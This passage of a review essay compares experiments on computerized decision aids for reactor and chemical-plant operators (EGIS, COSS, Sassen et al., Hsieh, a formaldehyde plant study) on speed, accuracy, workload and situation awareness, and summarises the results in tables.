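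Nearly all of the time saved came with the task list, and adding the overview saved only another 46 seconds. The diagnosis was already settled in this trial, so people were faster mainly because the system selected the relevant steps for them. A well-designed procedure screen could do some of that selection without AI.

The SACRI scores are the most useful part of the trial. SACRI, here a set of 12 questions, tests whether people know which plant readings are stable and which are drifting. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5. Unlike SART, it doesn't depend on people's opinion of their own understanding. SACRI scores were higher with EGIS, whereas in the formaldehyde study the suggestion group scored lower than the procedure group on spoken questions.

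Only EGIS with the overview scored significantly higher than paper on SACRI. Kang and colleagues conclude that people needed all the supporting information to gain awareness. The averages fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The score rose by 0.095 with the task list and another 0.106 with the overview, but neither increase was significant by itself. Still, the result counts against the idea that advice must make operators less aware. It also fits the explanation that the formaldehyde box lowered awareness by leaving out information, since this version of EGIS put the information back.

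Practice could account for part of the improvement. With seven students and 21 runs, each student probably worked under all three conditions, but Kang and colleagues don't give the order and describe only one accident. If everyone started with paper and then handled the same leak twice more, they would have got faster even without an aid.

### Licensed crews in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested its Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) with operators from a real reactor. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies in a full-scale simulator. Two crews of three licensed operators took part in 2016, and a third crew from the same plant took part in 2017.

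The 2016 crews dealt with a fault in the system that cleans and replenishes the reactor's cooling water. They did so on three versions of the control board:

- their plant's existing analogue board, with dials and switches
- a digital board with large overview screens and touchscreens
- the digital board with COSS, which highlighted the faulty component and provided an on-screen procedure with live plant readings

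COSS added on-screen procedures and a diagnosis at the same time, so the comparison couldn't have separated their effects even with many more crews. The fault also behaved slightly differently on the COSS board, and each crew handled much the same event three times.

Ulrich and colleagues interviewed the crews after each run rather than comparing times or error rates, which they considered of limited value with so few operators. The operators liked having live readings inside the procedure steps and wanted help with diagnosis, but they didn't want the system to act without their permission. They also wanted to see how the system had reached a diagnosis so that they could check it.

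In the 2017 study, the diagnostic software identified a problem within 18 seconds during a small coolant leak, while the plant's own alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. The 18 seconds is the software's detection time, not the crew's reaction time. The software couldn't tell whether the pipe was leaking or blocked, and it could narrow the location only to a stretch of the line. COSS still recommended a procedure that isolated the line and kept the plant running.

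In another run, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. COSS highlighted the seal, and the crew confirmed the leak from the pump pressures within two minutes. Ulrich and colleagues report no run of either leak without COSS, so any gain from it is unmeasured. But both cases resemble the tank scenarios in the formaldehyde plant, where the suggestion group's advantage came mostly from starting earlier. The head start could be longer for a slow leak than for a sudden loss of nitrogen, because the alarm takes longer to go off.

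The operators were positive about COSS overall but worried about tunnel vision. In the leak scenario, they thought the highlighted components could draw attention away from the most important reading, the reduced flow. Some had the same concern about the on-screen procedures. Operators who used them at the control board felt they might respond faster but would concentrate on the procedure instead of the rest of the plant. A procedure panel may therefore narrow attention even without AI.

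The 2017 crew also tried a simpler COSS for the turbine, which pointed out faults but didn't prescribe a procedure. When a sensor was faulty, it replaced the bad reading with an estimate and displayed a message saying so. The operators liked this version too, particularly when it graphed the discrepancy. The researchers had scripted the warnings for four chosen faults, so the crew was approving the display more than a working diagnostic system.

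### Multiple and unfamiliar faults

An older experiment is the best evidence on whether advice helps more when a fault is harder to diagnose. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built a knowledge-based system that detected faults in a simulated nuclear plant and inferred their causes and consequences. One group of operators used the system, while a control group did the same task in a model of a normally equipped control room.

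The group with the system did better at diagnosing malfunctions caused by multiple failures and malfunctions they hadn't practised in training. The researchers had not known whether the system would help operators, overload them or leave them with too little to do.

Sassen and colleagues' results may differ from the formaldehyde results, where the suggestion group lost its advantage in the hardest scenario, because the two experiments made the task hard in different ways. Sassen and colleagues asked people to find the cause, which their system was built to do. In the formaldehyde cooling fault, the supervisor told everyone the cause, and the remaining difficulty was controlling a reactor whose fault they couldn't repair. Advice could well help with complicated diagnoses but not with controlling a reactor in that state.

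An aid can help operators solve faults without giving a diagnosis. *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid in performance* describes an experiment in which a simple help facility made up for gaps in operators' knowledge of a system. The proportion of faults they solved correctly rose from 62% to 89%, which removed about 70% of the errors. Designers of an AI suggestion box would need to compare it with a similar help facility before they could credit a gain in accuracy to the AI's recommendations.

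### Recent designs and language models

Engineers are producing new designs faster than they are testing them on operators. Cho and Lee (2026) presented one such design in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* at the PSAM 18 risk-assessment conference in July. Their display gives several candidate diagnoses with confidence levels and lists the readings behind them. It also shows whether any sensor looks faulty and how long the operator has before the reactor shuts down automatically. These features address many of the formaldehyde box's weaknesses, but the paper covers only design and implementation and has no evidence about how operators perform with the display.

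*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers power-grid operators a choice of plans for preventing overloaded lines, looking up to 24 hours ahead. The operator keeps full control. The paper leaves the tool's effect on operators' decisions, learning and trust to be investigated. Even a successful trial would be weak evidence that AI suggestions help when a tank could implode within minutes, because grid operators planning hours ahead have time to compare several options.

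None of the aids that people used in the experiments above was a language model. A language-model assistant could answer an operator's questions, such as why the nitrogen supply might be at fault, providing the explanation that the formaldehyde box left out. Operators would also need time to question it and read its answers, and it could suggest a fault that no engineer had listed. The existing results can't show how these differences would affect operators' performance overall. A useful trial would give both groups the same procedure panel and the assistant to only one.

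### What student results can say about professionals

The gains from Hsieh's aid and EGIS were measured in students. The direction of these gains is more likely to hold for licensed operators than their size is. Suppose a student needs 15 minutes to complete a response with paper procedures, and a licensed operator needs 8 because she knows where to look. An aid that cuts both times to 3 minutes saves the student 12 minutes and the operator 5.

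The operator might also take longer than 3 minutes with the aid. Ulrich and colleagues note that operators are trained to look for confirmation after each control action. A professional would probably keep doing this even if the aid's list left it out. These checks would reduce the gain in speed but might protect the operator's awareness of the plant.

Professionals may benefit most from help with faults they haven't practised, which would fit the results of Sassen and colleagues. Such help would be valuable because training can't cover every combination of failures. However, an aid's designers are also most likely to have missed the rare combinations.

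Kang and colleagues are more optimistic. Their students' performance varied a lot with paper procedures, depending on how well they knew the simulator, but was more consistent with EGIS. The researchers suggest that EGIS could also narrow the gaps between licensed operators, who differ in skill too.

I don't think this follows.

Halving everyone's time also halves the differences between their times. If students took 20 to 28 minutes on paper and half as long with EGIS, the range would shrink from 8 minutes to 4, although the slowest would still take 40% longer than the fastest. Students also differ in how well they know the simulator, while licensed operators know their own control room and differ in other ways.

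The students' results show how an aid affects the person reading it, but a reactor crew has to share the information. The COSS researchers tried giving the system to the supervisor at a desk, with a copy at the control board, and also tried giving it to the operators at the board while the supervisor oversaw them. The operators suggested that the supervisor should be able to follow their progress through the procedure while keeping a broad view of the plant. That arrangement might counter tunnel vision, but if all three people watched the same highlighted component, the crew would lose much of the benefit of having three people.

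Experiments with crews also require more operators, because each crew of three produces only one result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.8, researchers would need about 26 crews with the aid and 26 without, or 156 operators. If each crew worked under both conditions, about 15 crews could be enough, assuming a moderate correlation (0.5) between a crew's two results.

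That number is realistic. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes a simulator study of situation awareness with 33 licensed operators and 8 other trained participants. They worked in teams of two or three, which means there were between 14 and 20 teams. The study tested a model of awareness, not an aid, but a similar group could compare AI suggestions with on-screen procedures if each team handled different, equally difficult faults under the two conditions.

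### Where the results agree

The most consistent finding is that people were faster with an aid. This was true of Hsieh's aid, both versions of EGIS and the formaldehyde box in the tank scenarios. People saved the most time where the aid removed most of the steps.

Accuracy improved in the experiments by Hsieh and by Sassen and colleagues, which tested whether people could identify the right procedure or the cause of a fault. It did not clearly improve in the EGIS trial that counted errors or in the formaldehyde tank scenarios, where most people succeeded anyway.

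The studies differ more on workload. Hsieh's aid and EGIS reduced it, while the formaldehyde box had no clear effect except on frustration. Expertise can't explain the difference, because the participants in all of these experiments were mostly students. The comparison condition is a more likely reason, since the procedure group in the formaldehyde study could already find instructions easily. The type of help could also matter, because EGIS removed dozens of checks, while the formaldehyde box gave people a second source to read. Testing EGIS against computer-based procedures, as Kang and Lee first planned, would help separate these explanations.

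The studies' results go in opposite directions only for awareness. The EGIS version with a plant overview improved it, and the formaldehyde box may have reduced it. The different displays may not explain this, because the comparison groups and the questions also differed, and the EGIS result comes from seven students.

| Study | Participants | Events | Help tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
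| Sassen and colleagues | Operators in two groups | Single and multiple faults | Causes and consequences | Ordinary control room |
| Hsieh | 32 graduate students | Abnormal events | Likely procedures | Original diagnosis process |
| Ulrich and colleagues | 3 licensed crews | Cooling-system and turbine faults | Early warning and diagnosis, some with on-screen procedures | Analogue and digital boards (2016) |
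| Kang and Lee, 2024 | 17 students | Reactor emergency | Necessary actions and diagnosis | Paper procedures |
| Kang and colleagues | 7 graduate students | Coolant leak | Necessary actions, with or without overview | Paper procedures |
| Formaldehyde plant experiment | 92 people, mostly students | Two tank faults and an alarm flood | Diagnosis, actions and settings | On-screen procedures |

In the results below, a dash means that the study provides no measured comparison.

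| Study | Speed | Accuracy | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sassen and colleagues | – | Better on multiple and unpractised faults | – | – |
| Hsieh | 25% less time | Up 18% | Lower | – |
| Ulrich and colleagues | – | – | – | – |
| Kang and Lee, 2024 | 82% less time | Too few errors to tell | Lower | Two SART ratings better |
| Kang and colleagues | 45–48% less time | – | Lower | Higher |
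| Formaldehyde plant experiment | Faster on tank faults, no clear gain in the flood | No significant difference in failures | Only frustration lower | Possibly lower |
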